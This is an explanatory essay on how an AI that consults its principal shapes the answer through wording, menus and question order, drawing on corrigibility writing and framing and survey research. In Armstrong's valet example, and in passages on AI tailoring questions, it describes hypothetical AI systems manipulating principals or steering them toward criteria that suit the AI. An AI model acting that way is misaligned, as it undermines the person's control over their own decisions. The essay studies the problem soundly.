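# Framing and agenda-setting power of an AI that asks its principal questions

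## What an AI decides when it asks a person to decide

A principal is a person or group that an AI system acts for and whose answers it seeks. The term comes from law and economics, where a lawyer or an estate agent acts for a principal. An AI system can have several principals at once. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, names three: Anthropic itself, the businesses that build products on Claude, and the people who use those products. Claude should trust them in roughly that order, although users have some entitlements that a business cannot override.

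Many proposals for safe AI have the system consult its principal before it acts. Consulting is a form of elicitation, which means finding out what someone wants by asking them or offering them choices. A survey is elicitation, and so is a waiter's question about how a customer would like a steak. When an AI consults someone, it usually writes the question, and how it writes the question can change the person's answer.

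### Why designers want an AI to ask

An AI that is trying to serve someone can still be wrong about what that person wants. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Paul Christiano calls an AI aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. He compares it to a human assistant who is doing their best but may not work out what the right thing is. The obvious way for the AI to make fewer of these mistakes is to ask the person.

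In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024), Seth Herd describes an approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. Herd calls the approach "do what I mean and check" and models it on a good employee. When the boss first requests a set of reports, this employee repeats back which reports they will prepare, where the information will come from and when they will finish. Before setting up a European division, the employee brings the boss several possible plans, because each would open some opportunities and close others. Even if the employee is quite sure that the boss longs for a holiday, they do not arrange cover for the boss's work without asking. Herd argues that designers of such an AI would not have to specify human values precisely and in advance, since people can work out what they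 want as they go.

Asking also keeps authority with people. OpenAI argued in March 2026 that its models should follow applicable instructions from people and should not pursue the benefit of humanity on their own. It wrote that training models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of the social good would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Anthropic applies a similar idea to single requests. Claude should not assume too much about what a user "really" wants, and should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

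AI systems in everyday use already ask their users many questions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied Claude Code, the company's programming assistant. When Claude stopped on its own, the most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Another 13% of stops were to clarify a vague request, and 11% were to seek approval. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted it. Claude itself classified the reasons, and Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. Even so, on difficult work the AI seems to choose when the person steps in more often than the person does.

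### What the asker still controls

Suppose a person tells an assistant to book travel to a meeting in another city, and the assistant asks whether they would like the cheap flight with one stop or the direct flight. The person picks the direct flight. By then the assistant has already decided:

- whether to ask at all, when it could have booked the usual flight
- which question to put, since it could have asked about the time of arrival
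- which options to offer, here two flights and no train
- what words to use, such as "cheap" for a fare that is 10% lower
- which consequences to mention, leaving out the three extra hours that the stop adds
- what order to put the options in.

The set of options in one question is its menu, so adding the train would change the menu. A frame is any feature of how a choice is presented that does not change the options or their consequences, so replacing "cheap" with "10% lower" changes only the frame. The remark about three extra hours is harder to classify because it gives the person new information without changing how long the journey takes.

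Users seldom see how current systems make each of these decisions. In *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026), an agent that handles matters such as orders and refunds first classifies whatever it does not know. It labels a gap "epistemic" if it lacks a fact, such as an order number or a policy rule, and "aleatoric" if the customer has yet to choose, for example between two colours or two refund methods. The distinction is sensible, but the agent decides which label applies. If it mistakes a matter of preference for a matter of fact, it can look up an answer and carry on without the customer ever learning that there was a choice.

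An AI that asks a question often chooses the subject and the possible answers together. The system in *Uncertainty as a Planning Signal* (2026) selects one attribute and four options, then has a language model turn them into a friendly question of one or two sentences. If the system never selects a restaurant's noise level, for example, the subject does not come up. When it makes a recommendation, its template calls for a "confident and concise" sentence and has no place for the likelihood it assigned to the runners-up.

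Claude Code leaves still more of the drafting to the model. Anthropic explains in its developer documentation that Claude writes both the questions and the possible answers. It can ask up to four questions at a time, with two to four options each, and developers who build on the tool cannot add their own questions to this flow. According to the developer guide *Human-in-the-Loop*, every option has a label of one to five words and an explanation of one or two sentences. If a firm is choosing between two databases and may use the one it picks for a decade, Claude has to select the few consequences that fit in that space.

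Anthropic acknowledges that the options will not always cover what users want, and tells developers how to add an "Other" choice with room for free text. LangChain, which makes software for building AI agents, always includes that choice in its equivalent tool, according to its *ASK_USER_TOOL_DESCRIPTION*. An "Other" choice is a safeguard for a person who already has another option in mind, but it does much less for someone who relies on the list to learn what the options are.

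Designers also have to decide how much to show. The assistant in *MAESTRO* (2026) can filter, sort and highlight the items on a user's screen and add details to them. Its instructions are to show only the details needed for the current request, and to add further context only if the user asks for it or safety requires it. This keeps the screen readable but hides drawbacks the user doesn't know to ask about. The assistant also may not sort or filter unless the user has given it a criterion or a relevant preference, so at least some of its influence depends on what the user has said.

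The order of the questions matters as well as the order of the options. Martino Banchio, an economist at Bocconi University, gives the example of an assistant that is asked for a restaurant and responds by asking whether the user wants meat or fish, whether the place should be elegant or informal, and what the budget is. Each question is reasonable, but Banchio writes that by the end the user feels that the assistant chose the restaurant.

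### The valet and the photo albums

In *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong examined the problem using a human servant in place of the AI. He roughly defines corrigibility as being helpful to the user while keeping the user in control. In his example, an ageing billionaire is about to write a will dividing his money among his grandnephews. The billionaire asks his valet to bring the family photo albums to look through while he decides.

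The billionaire does not have time to go through every album. If the valet puts a few charming pictures of one nephew on top, or a few unpleasant ones, he can skew what the billionaire remembers and therefore what he writes. Every photograph is genuine and the billionaire makes the decision himself, yet Armstrong does not hesitate to call this manipulative.

Armstrong says it would be much better for the valet to bring a representative cross-section. The valet would still have to choose how to select it, because a selection can be representative in more than one way. He could bring ten pictures of each nephew, which would give them all equal attention, or sample the albums evenly, in which case the nephew who visited most often would appear most often. Both methods are fair in a sense, but they could lead to different wills.

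Armstrong would prefer the valet to ask what criteria the billionaire wants to use, and then to choose pictures that are representative and relevant to those criteria. The billionaire replies that he cares only whether his grandnephews were kind and considerate, but the valet knows that he also values flattery and would admit it if gently coaxed. Should the valet coax him? If not, should he include the evidence of flattery anyway? And what if the billionaire would admit the truth only after a manipulative conversation? Armstrong adds a version in which the billionaire is going senile and wants to decide as he would have in his prime, but is mistaken about what he was like then. The valet could follow the preferences the billionaire has now, the ones he had in his prime, or the ones he believes he had.

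In the last version there is no will. The billionaire wants to give his money to a good charity but has only vague ideas about what makes a charity good. He asks the valet to teach him what criteria to use and then help him pick. The valet could talk about administrative costs, appeal to his emotions, or focus on health, animals or economic development, all of which fit the billionaire's present ideas. Armstrong writes that the valet has "almost unlimited power" over both the choice and the values the billionaire will hold afterwards. When there was a will, the valet could at least check his selection against a criterion his employer had stated, but here the criterion comes out of a conversation that the valet is leading.

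Armstrong concludes that a list of forbidden techniques, such as tricks, threats and slanted information, cannot define corrigible behaviour, because a capable AI might reach the same result by pleasanter means. Judging the result itself would require knowing what the person truly values, which is what the AI was asking about. Christiano replied that one can instead look at what the AI is trying to achieve, but the researcher Wei Dai doubted that this would be enough. Armstrong's argument is strongest in the charity case. When a principal has firm criteria and can state them, his advice to the valet already removes much of the room for steering.

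### What greater capability adds

An AI that can predict a person's answer to each version of a question chooses the answer when it chooses the version, whereas a valet can only guess how his employer will react to a photograph. Suppose a yes-or-no question has two possible wordings, and that of 100 people, 50 would say yes only to the first and 50 only to the second. An AI that uses the same wording for everyone gets 50 yeses, whichever it uses. If it can tell the two groups apart, it can tailor the wording to each person and get 100 yeses, or none. Tailoring doesn't affect people who would give the same answer to both wordings, so the AI's power depends on how many people the wording can sway and how well it can predict each person's answer.

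Banchio's research with colleagues from Stanford and Reddit concerns an assistant that cannot yet make such predictions and has to steer users without fully knowing their tastes. An assistant that always follows the same logic does badly, like a waiter who always recommends the most expensive dish first. Some diners accept the recommendation, but others ignore the waiter from then on. The assistant does better if it randomly varies the order of its questions and recommendations. This limit on steering comes from not knowing the user's tastes, so an assistant with a long record of the user's past choices would presumably be less limited.

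A capable AI also sees options that its principal cannot. An agent that has read an entire codebase may know of six ways to fix a bug and present only three, and a user who has not read the code cannot tell that any are missing. The agent's help is also most valuable in such cases, because the user would not have found even those three without it.

Armstrong imagines, as the extreme case, an AI that could convince anyone of anything in a gentle and enjoyable hour of conversation. Herd concedes that an AI that took instruction-following to an extreme might manipulate its principal into giving the instructions it preferred. Herd therefore proposes starting early. If capability grows slowly, people can ask the system how it would interpret various commands, and can shut it down and rebuild it if they dislike the answers, before it is able to manipulate them. Herd accepts that the risks might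 rule out this approach in a fast transition.

### Aims, good intentions and habits

An AI that asks questions may have aims of its own or aims its owner gave it. Banchio asks whether a company that earns money from advertising has an interest in showing people the best restaurant or the one that paid most, and whether a platform that profits from attention has an interest in ending the conversation. The user still makes the final choice, which limits the assistant's influence, but the user chooses only among the options it presents. An AI might also acquire a reason to prefer answers that make its task easier. The researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on Armstrong's post, described a valet who persuades the billionaire to care about administrative costs because that makes charities easier for the valet to evaluate.

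A well-meaning valet might do the same thing. If he brings up administrative costs because he has noticed that the billionaire is very frugal, Shah considers that acceptable. The billionaire hears the same words in both cases, and a transcript of the conversation might not reveal which valet he had. Shah adds that the valet would ideally set out all the arguments he thinks could persuade the billionaire, and ask him which way of being persuaded he would endorse. That question is better than most, but the valet still has to write it, and even with the best intentions he may leave out an argument that did not occur to him.

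Other askers aren't aiming for a particular answer but still steer people through habit. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) advises listing the most likely option first and, where it makes sense, selecting it in advance, so that people can finish quickly without reading the rest. It also recommends learning from what people select to improve the list. But if some users accept the first option because it is first, the system will treat their choice as evidence of what they like and keep that option first.

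Armstrong hoped that certain techniques, such as making an AI indifferent to its effect on a person, could at best turn its manipulation into "a random walk rather than a goal directed process". But a fixed habit of presentation isn't random, because it favours the same kind of option in every conversation, even though nobody intends the result. Investigators who examined the system's motives would find nothing wrong, but they could detect the effect by putting the same options to similar people in a different order.

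## Framing effects and whether a true preference lies beneath them

For about half a century, psychologists have presented the same options to similar people in different ways and compared their answers. When the change in presentation alone changes the answer, they call it a framing effect. Many of these effects are large, and some are hard to explain if people hold a settled preference that the question merely uncovers. An AI could therefore treat framing effects as measurement error only when they are small and occasional.

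### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease that would otherwise kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes, one with a certain result and the other a gamble. One group of 152 read how many people each programme would save, and another group of 155 read how many would die.

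| Wording | Sure programme | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people saved: 72% chose this | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody: 28% |
| Deaths | 400 people die: 22% chose this | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die: 78% |

If 200 of the 600 live, 400 die, so both rows describe the same two programmes. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

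Tversky and Kahneman use prospect theory to explain why people prefer the sure programme when outcomes are described as lives saved, but the gamble when they are described as deaths. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further gain or loss counts for a little less than the one before. When people read "saved", they tend to start from 600 deaths and count gains. When they read "die", they tend to start from no deaths and count losses. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated that a gain of x dollars feels worth roughly x to the power 0.88. If lives followed the same curve, and people took the probabilities at face value, a one-third chance of saving 600 people would feel worth about 88% as much as saving 200 for certain, so people would choose the sure programme. A two-thirds chance of 600 deaths would feel about 95% as bad as 400 certain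 deaths, so they would choose the gamble.

Each student saw only one wording, so we cannot tell which of them would have answered differently under the other, but we can put limits on how many. Under one wording, 72% chose the sure programme, and under the other, 22% did. If each student had a fixed answer to each wording, between 50% and 72% would have switched from the sure programme to the gamble.

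### How well the result has held up

Later studies also find the effect, though mostly a smaller one. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, repeated the disease problem with 6,271 people across 36 samples. They measured an effect of d = 0.60, compared with 1.13 in the original experiment. d expresses a difference in standard deviations, and 0.60 corresponds roughly to 63% choosing the sure programme under one wording and 37% under the other. The effect was statistically significant in 86% of the samples.

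*Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* (Rachev, Han and colleagues, 2021) found a framing effect of d = 0.69 among 88,181 people in 47 countries, although the size varied between countries. Steiger and Kühberger's 2018 meta-analysis of framing experiments found an effect of 0.52 after correcting for publication bias. Framing shifts moral judgments by a similar amount. McDonald (2021) pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants and found d = 0.50 when different people saw the different wordings, but also found signs of publication bias.

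Having seen the problem before seems to give little protection against the framing effect. In *Online panels in social science research*, about a quarter of the workers recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk had already seen it, but prior exposure did not change the size of the effect. Among these workers, 73.7% chose the sure programme when they read about lives saved and 41.0% when they read about deaths.

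A serious objection to calling these answers inconsistent is that the two descriptions may not mean the same thing to a reader. "200 people will be saved" leaves out the other 400, and a reader may take it to mean that at least 200 will be saved. A reader may also take "400 people will die" to mean at least 400, which makes the same programme sound worse. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, tested this with 1,697 American adults, who made choices about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. With the usual descriptions, the share of choices for the gamble differed by 23.7 percentage points between the two frames. When both options stated the good and bad outcomes in full, participants chose the gamble 25.0% of the time in the gain frame and 34.9% in the loss frame. Incomplete description therefore seems to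 account for more than half of the effect, but a gap of about ten points remains.

DeKay also varied which half of each option people read. One version described the sure option only by the people it would save and the gamble only by its chance of saving no one, and 11.3% of choices went to the gamble. Another described the sure option only by the people who would die and the gamble only by the chance that no one would, and 82.3% of choices went to the gamble. Every statement was true in both versions, and readers could have worked out the missing half. An AI choosing between these two descriptions would have had great power over the result.

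People may also have good reason to respond to how an option is described. Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie have shown that a speaker's choice between logically equivalent descriptions often carries information. Someone who calls a glass half empty has usually just seen it full. A user who hears an assistant describe an operation by its survival rate may reasonably infer that the assistant favors the operation. If the assistant chose that wording out of habit, the user will be wrong about the assistant's opinion, even though the survival rate is accurate.

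These choices are mostly imagined, which limits what they can show about real ones. Rachev and colleagues found no relation between the framing effect and how well people said they followed pandemic safety measures. They concluded that framing might have little effect in public health messages. That evidence is less relevant to an assistant's question, because the assistant may act on the user's answer alone.

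### Changing the way people answer

The form of answer a question asks for can reverse how people rank two options, even when the descriptions of those options stay the same. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed this in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971). They gave 173 students pairs of bets with almost equal average payoffs. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an average of $3.95. The riskier bet offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an average of $3.94.

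The students first chose between the bets in each pair, and later put a price on each bet separately. Of the students, 127 (73%) put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safer bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and adjust down too little, while people choosing between bets focus more on the odds. The two researchers later found the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to show that poor incentives or confusion had produced the result, but the reversals persisted under their controls.

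A smaller change to the task can also affect what people decide. In *Framing the Default*, people decided between two medications by choosing one or rejecting one. On average, 74.9% ended up with the cheaper medication when they chose and 58.4% when they rejected. A manager could therefore end up with a different supplier depending on whether an assistant asks which of two to keep or which to drop.

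### Consistent answers from an arbitrary start

*"Coherent Arbitrariness"* (2003), by Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec, gives reason to doubt that a real preference can be recognised by its consistency. The researchers showed 55 business students several products, including wines, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars and said whether they would buy each product at that price. The students then stated the most they would pay for each product, knowing that they might really have to buy it.

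Students whose digits fell in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95% valued the keyboard above a simpler trackball. An irrelevant number had set the general level of their prices, but the students still ranked the products sensibly, so an AI that checked their answers against each other would have found little wrong.

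It is unclear how often this happens with prices. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated the procedure in 2012 and found only very weak effects on the prices of ordinary goods. Anchors, the numbers people see before they give an estimate, affect guesses about facts much more reliably. Klein and colleagues found effects between d = 1.17 and d = 2.42 for questions such as how many babies are born each day in the United States. Anchors may have the most influence when people have little other information, in which case they would affect unfamiliar purchases more than weekly ones.

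Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested whether people would notice if their choice was switched after they made it. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), 120 participants looked at pairs of photographs of faces and pointed to the one they found more attractive. In some trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the switch at once in only about 13% of these trials. Including suspicions they reported only afterwards, they detected no more than 26%. Many explained their choice by pointing to features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. The researchers called the failure to notice the switch "choice blindness".

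Choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that their choice has been switched, extends to moral opinions. In 2012 Hall, Johansson and Strandberg had 160 people fill in a questionnaire on moral issues, then secretly reversed the meaning of two statements each person had rated. When participants went back over their answers, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement as their own, and many argued for it. This is a problem for assistants that summarise what the user has decided and ask for confirmation, because a user who confirms a summary, and even gives reasons for it, may have wanted something else a minute earlier.

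### Writing the frame into the mathematics

Standard choice theory describes a person with a choice function c(A), the option they pick from a menu A. In *(A, f): Choice with Frames* (2008), Yuval Salant and Ariel Rubinstein add the frame f, so the function becomes c(A, f). For a student who switches in the disease problem, A contains the sure programme and the gamble, c(A, saved) is the sure programme, and c(A, die) is the gamble. An assistant that stores only "prefers the sure programme" omits f, which it would have needed to predict the student's answer.

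Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel asked in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009) what one can still say about a person's welfare when choices depend on the frame. Their rule places x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the menu and whatever the frame. Take a traveller who can go by direct flight, one-stop flight or overnight coach. An assistant lists either the prices first or the journey times first, and the traveller chooses as follows:

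| Menu | Prices first | Journey times first |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, one-stop | One-stop | Direct |
| Direct, coach | Direct | Direct |
| One-stop, coach | One-stop | One-stop |
| All three | One-stop | Direct |

The traveller never takes the coach when either flight is on offer, so both flights rank above it. But the traveller sometimes takes the one-stop flight when the direct one is available, and sometimes the reverse, so the rule leaves the two flights unranked. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent traveller would switch to whichever flight became one euro cheaper, while this one might still take the direct flight whenever journey times are presented first.

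The rule never ranks options in a circle. Suppose it ranked x above y, y above z, and z above x. A person offered all three could not choose any of them, because each would rank below another. But the person has to choose one, so the circle is impossible. An AI that follows the rule can therefore eliminate every option that ranks below another and still have at least one left, though it may have several.

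Under this rule, an AI that always asks in the same way will seem to know more about its principal than one that varies its questions. Because x must beat y in every frame to rank above it, testing another frame can remove a ranking but never add one. If the assistant had only ever listed prices first, it would have recorded a firm preference for the one-stop flight over the direct one.

Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to discard choices that the person made under a misunderstanding, which can restore some rankings. If the analyst discards the answers given with prices first, the direct flight ranks higher, but if the analyst discards the others, the one-stop flight does, even though the traveller has said nothing new. Whoever decides which frames are misleading therefore decides the ranking, and the choices themselves cannot justify that decision.

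### Whether there is an answer to find

Many economists supply that reason by assuming that people have true preferences and make mistakes in acting on them. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, for example, ask what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited ability to reason and complete self-control. An AI that accepted this view would try to estimate people's mistakes and correct for them. It might end up doing something the person had never asked for in any frame.

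Sometimes the idea of a mistake fits very well. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two decisions at once:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000.

Most people (73%) picked the sure gain with the risky loss, and only 3% picked the risky gain with the sure loss. Together, the first pair gives a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The second gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better whatever happens. When another 86 people saw the totals, all chose the better pair. An assistant that asked the two questions separately would get clear answers to both but leave most people worse off than if it had combined the options first.

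The disease problem has no such solution, because neither programme is better in every outcome. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden make a similar point in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). They argue that economists who subtract errors picture each human as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives no grounds for believing in that agent. Suppose people in a cafeteria take whichever of cake or fruit is at the front. Someone with perfect attention, knowledge and self-control might still find cake more tempting when it is nearer, without making any error of reasoning that could be corrected. The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that one can correct plain mistakes without believing in an inner rational agent. That seems right for the added-up gambles, but it doesn't help to choose between the descriptions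 "200 saved" and "400 dead".

Stuart Armstrong, who devised the example of the valet and the photo albums, found a related obstacle for machines. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), he and Sören Mindermann treat behaviour as the product of what a person wants and how they turn wants into actions, both of which are unknown. The same behaviour fits a person who pursues their goals competently and a person with exactly opposite goals who always acts against them. More observations don't help, since both accounts predict all of them, and Armstrong and Mindermann prove that favouring simple explanations does not reliably pick out the sensible one. Someone therefore has to give the AI assumptions about what counts as an error.

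Charles Plott's discovered preference hypothesis, proposed in 1996, holds that people respond impulsively to an unfamiliar task at first, but come to act on stable preferences after practice with real consequences. John List found support for this at a sports-card show in 2003. He gave visitors one of two collectable items at random and let them swap it for the other. If ownership made no difference, about half should have swapped. About 45% of the professional dealers did, but only 23% of the other visitors.

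If Plott is right, an AI should let people try things when little is at stake, show them what happened, ask again, and trust the later answers more. That works for choosing weekly groceries, but nobody gets much practice at writing a will. People can also learn the wrong lesson from practice. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden ran repeated experimental markets in 2003 and found that people's bids moved towards the prices they had just seen. They became more consistent, but perhaps because they had learned what others would pay.

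### Preferences made in the answering

Slovic, who helped to discover these reversals, concludes instead that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it. John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson describe how this might work in *The Adaptive Decision Maker* (1993). People have several strategies for choosing, such as weighing every feature or discarding any option that fails on the most important one. They pick a strategy based on the effort it takes and the accuracy they need, and the layout of the choice affects both. Changing the layout can therefore change the strategy, and so the preference people form, without distorting one they already had.

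For an AI, this would mean that some questions have no answer until it asks them. It could not then defend its wording as the best way to bring out the truth, and would have to show that it had helped the person decide well. In 1999, Payne, Bettman and David Schkade compared forming preferences to building a house, and proposed a "building code" for people who measure preferences. Some recent agents openly help users form preferences as well as state them.

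Not all preferences need be constructed by the way a question is asked. Armstrong argues that human values are underdefined, meaning that the facts about a person settle some of their values and leave others open. A few people have firm views on press freedom, for example, while many others give answers that depend on which question a pollster asks first. Armstrong thinks it is a mistake to ask which of those answers is the real one. An AI also cannot fill the gaps neutrally. If someone wants different things when drunk and when sober, someone has to decide which wishes count, and the person will probably make that decision sober. Armstrong adds that where chance events can settle a value, a capable AI could arrange those events.

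An AI could test whether a person has a stable preference by asking about the same matter in several frames. If the answers agree, the preference is probably firm enough to act on. If they differ, the AI can tell the person so and let them think. Tversky and Kahneman could give each wording to a separate group, but an assistant often has only one user, who remembers the first question when answering the second. The assistant would therefore have to rely partly on what is known about how other people react to different frames.

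Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, base an approach to AI alignment on the premise that asking people about their preferences is an intervention that changes those people. They treat a person's preferences as part of the world that the AI affects. In their model, the next state of the world and of the person's preferences and beliefs depends on both the AI's action and an "interaction structure", which covers how the AI presents information and frames options. In their approach, the AI should pursue the person's well-being within limits on how it may change the person.

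One constraint limits the AI's influence on the person's preferences, written θ(t) at time t. The designers choose a baseline policy, such as minimal intervention, and estimate how far the expected θ(t) under the AI's policy differs from the expected θ(t) under the baseline. The difference must stay below a set limit at every step, and the sum over all steps must stay within a second fixed limit. This would restrain a system that slowly reshapes its user's preferences. It is less useful for a single question, because the baseline question must also be worded in some way. If the baseline wording describes lives saved, an AI that uses the same wording counts as having no influence, while one that describes deaths counts as having a great deal. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the right baseline depends on context, and they leave the choice open.

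They also assign the interaction structure to designers and institutions, and the action to the AI's learned policy. That division is hard to keep when an assistant such as Claude Code writes its own questions, because choosing the frame is then part of the AI's action.

Another of their limits is that the person, looking back at the end, should not judge that some readily available alternative would have been better. This would catch many choices that people come to regret. But the person looks back with the preferences that the interaction has left them with, and participants in Johansson and Hall's experiments readily endorsed faces they had turned down. A further limit forbids the AI from making the person's factual beliefs less accurate, which is a standard that doesn't depend on the person's approval. It would rule out a false death toll but allow an AI to say either that 200 people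 will be saved or that 400 will die.

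## What survey research found about question wording and order

Psychologists have mostly studied framing with gambles, prices and products. Survey researchers ask plainer questions, such as what people think of a law or want from a job, and most of what an assistant asks its user is closer to these than to the disease problem. Since the 1940s, survey researchers have tested how much answers depend on wording, usually with split-ballot experiments, in which similar groups of people answer different versions of the same question.

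### Four steps to an answer

In *The Psychology of Survey Response* (2000), Roger Tourangeau, Lance Rips and Kenneth Rasinski divide answering a question into four steps. A person works out what the question means, recalls relevant facts and feelings, combines them into a judgment, and fits that judgment to the available answers. The wording can affect any of these steps. Suppose an assistant asks a manager, "Are you happy with the current supplier?" The manager has to decide whether "happy" covers price as well as service, remember some deliveries, weigh the good ones against the late ones, and then say yes or no when the true answer might be "mostly".

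### What people take a question to mean

Some questions fail because respondents don't understand them. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, describe a study that asked 246 people what proportion of their evening viewing time they spent on news programmes. Very few knew what "proportion" meant, and only one knew how to work it out.

People can also understand every word of a question and still respond to its tone. In an experiment Donald Rugg reported in 1941, 62% of people said no when asked whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy. When asked whether it should forbid them, 46% said yes, although forbidding something is the same as not allowing it. Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask* quotes the explanation given at the time, that "forbid" makes the threat to civil liberties more apparent.

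Later research attributes much of this effect to how people turn their opinions into a yes or no. Hans-Jürgen Hippler and Norbert Schwarz found in 1986 that people without strong views tend to answer no whether they are asked about forbidding something or allowing it, because both sound like taking action. Bregje Holleman concluded from her experiments that people draw on much the same opinions for either question but translate them differently into yes and no. An undecided user might therefore say no to both "Should I block this sender?" and "Should I let this sender through?"

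An earlier question can change what a later one seems to cover. In an experiment by Kalton and colleagues, 34% of people said that driving standards in general had fallen, but only 27% said so if they had just answered a question about younger drivers. Some of them may have assumed that the general question excluded younger drivers.

### What comes to mind and how people weigh it

A list of answers reminds people of things they would not have thought of themselves. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked one group to say in their own words what they would most prefer in a job, and asked another to choose from a card with five options. Of those given the card, 59.1% picked important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment and 17.2% picked chances for advancement. Of those who answered freely, 21.3% mentioned stimulating work, the nearest equivalent to important work, and 1.8% mentioned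 promotion. Nearly 60% of the free answers, such as pleasant work or good conditions, fitted none of the five options, yet almost everyone who saw the card chose one.

Schuman and Presser then rewrote the list using the free answers, but it still covered only 58% of what people said unprompted. They also found indirect evidence that a well-made list sometimes classifies people more accurately than an open question. For example, a person who forgets to mention pay may still care about it a lot. They therefore did not conclude that open questions are always better.

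Reminders also affect reports of fact. In an American crime survey, half the sample first answered a long series of questions about neighbourhood safety and the police. This half then reported suffering about 20% more personal crimes and about 13% more property crimes than the other half. The researchers who analysed the results thought the extra questions had mostly improved the reporting.

At the judgment step, an earlier question can supply a standard of fairness. Stark and colleagues recount a 1948 experiment that asked Americans whether the United States should admit communist reporters and let them send news home. When this question came first, 37% said yes. When it followed a question about whether a communist country such as Russia should admit American reporters, 73% said yes. Support for sending American reporters also fell, from about 90% to 66%, when the question about communist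 reporters came first. Once people had answered for one side's reporters, they found it harder to answer differently for the other's.

In *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*, Stark and colleagues tested order effects of this kind on 25,640 people in 12 countries and found them wherever certain necessary conditions held. Neither answer about communist reporters is clearly a mistake, since someone who thinks of fairness only when reminded of it may still believe in it. But whoever orders the questions decides whether people are reminded before they answer.

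### Fitting the answer to the options

A person with no opinion may give one anyway if the question seems to expect it. Schuman and Presser asked about two proposed laws that few people, if any, had heard of, and 30% took a side. When the question offered "no opinion" as an answer, 10% or fewer did. On more ordinary topics, first asking "Do you have an opinion on this?" typically raised the share of "don't know" answers by 20 to 25 percentage points. The balance between the two sides mostly stayed the same among people who still gave an opinion, but the added "don't know" answers showed how many people had been answering with little or no opinion. For an assistant with one user, it may be more important to learn whether the user has much of an opinion than which side the user picks.

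Many people also agree with whatever statement they read. Schuman and Presser asked one group whether individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and 59.6% agreed. Another group read that social conditions are more to blame, and only 43.2% disagreed. Among people with an opinion, most of the first group blamed individuals and most of the second blamed social conditions. An assistant that proposes a plan and asks "Does that sound right?" is asking an agree-or-disagree question.

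The order of the options usually matters less. In written lists, people slightly favour the first option. When an interviewer reads the options aloud, people favour the last one in some studies, while order has almost no effect in others. Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues traced part of this variation to where interviewers pause.

Order can matter a lot when a question narrows the answer down in steps. In one telephone survey, interviewers asked some people whether their family income was above $5,000, then $7,500, and so on until the person said no. They started others at $25,000 and worked down until the person said yes. The share reporting an income of $15,000 or more was 37.5% going up and 63.7% going down. Income has a correct value, so at least one of these figures was badly wrong. An assistant that finds out a user's budget in the same way could be wrong by as much.

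### Careless answers and careful ones

Jon Krosnick proposed in 1991 that many of these effects come from satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling on an option that is good enough. A respondent who satisfices rushes through the four steps, or skips recall and judgment and gives an answer that looks reasonable. Agreeing, choosing the first acceptable option and saying "don't know" all save effort. The income result fits this account, because someone who wants the questions to end will stop too low on the way up and too high on the way down. Krosnick expected more satisficing when a question is difficult, the respondent finds such thinking hard, or the respondent has little motivation. A user who has already approved thirty steps of a long task may meet at least two of these conditions.

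Wording also changes the answers of educated people and people with fairly stable attitudes, so satisficing cannot be the whole explanation. In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992), John Zaller and Stanley Feldman argue that most people hold many considerations on an issue, some of them conflicting, and answer a question from the few that come to mind at that moment.

Suppose a user knows six considerations in favour of moving to a new supplier and four against, and answers a question about the move by recalling three at random and going with the majority. The user will say yes two times in three. If someone asks again later and the user thinks afresh, there is a 44% chance of a different answer. Now suppose the question mentions one of the drawbacks, which counts as one of the three, so the user recalls only two more. The user will say yes only if both are in favour, which has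 a 42% chance. The likely answer has changed from yes to no, although the user has learned nothing new and has not been careless.

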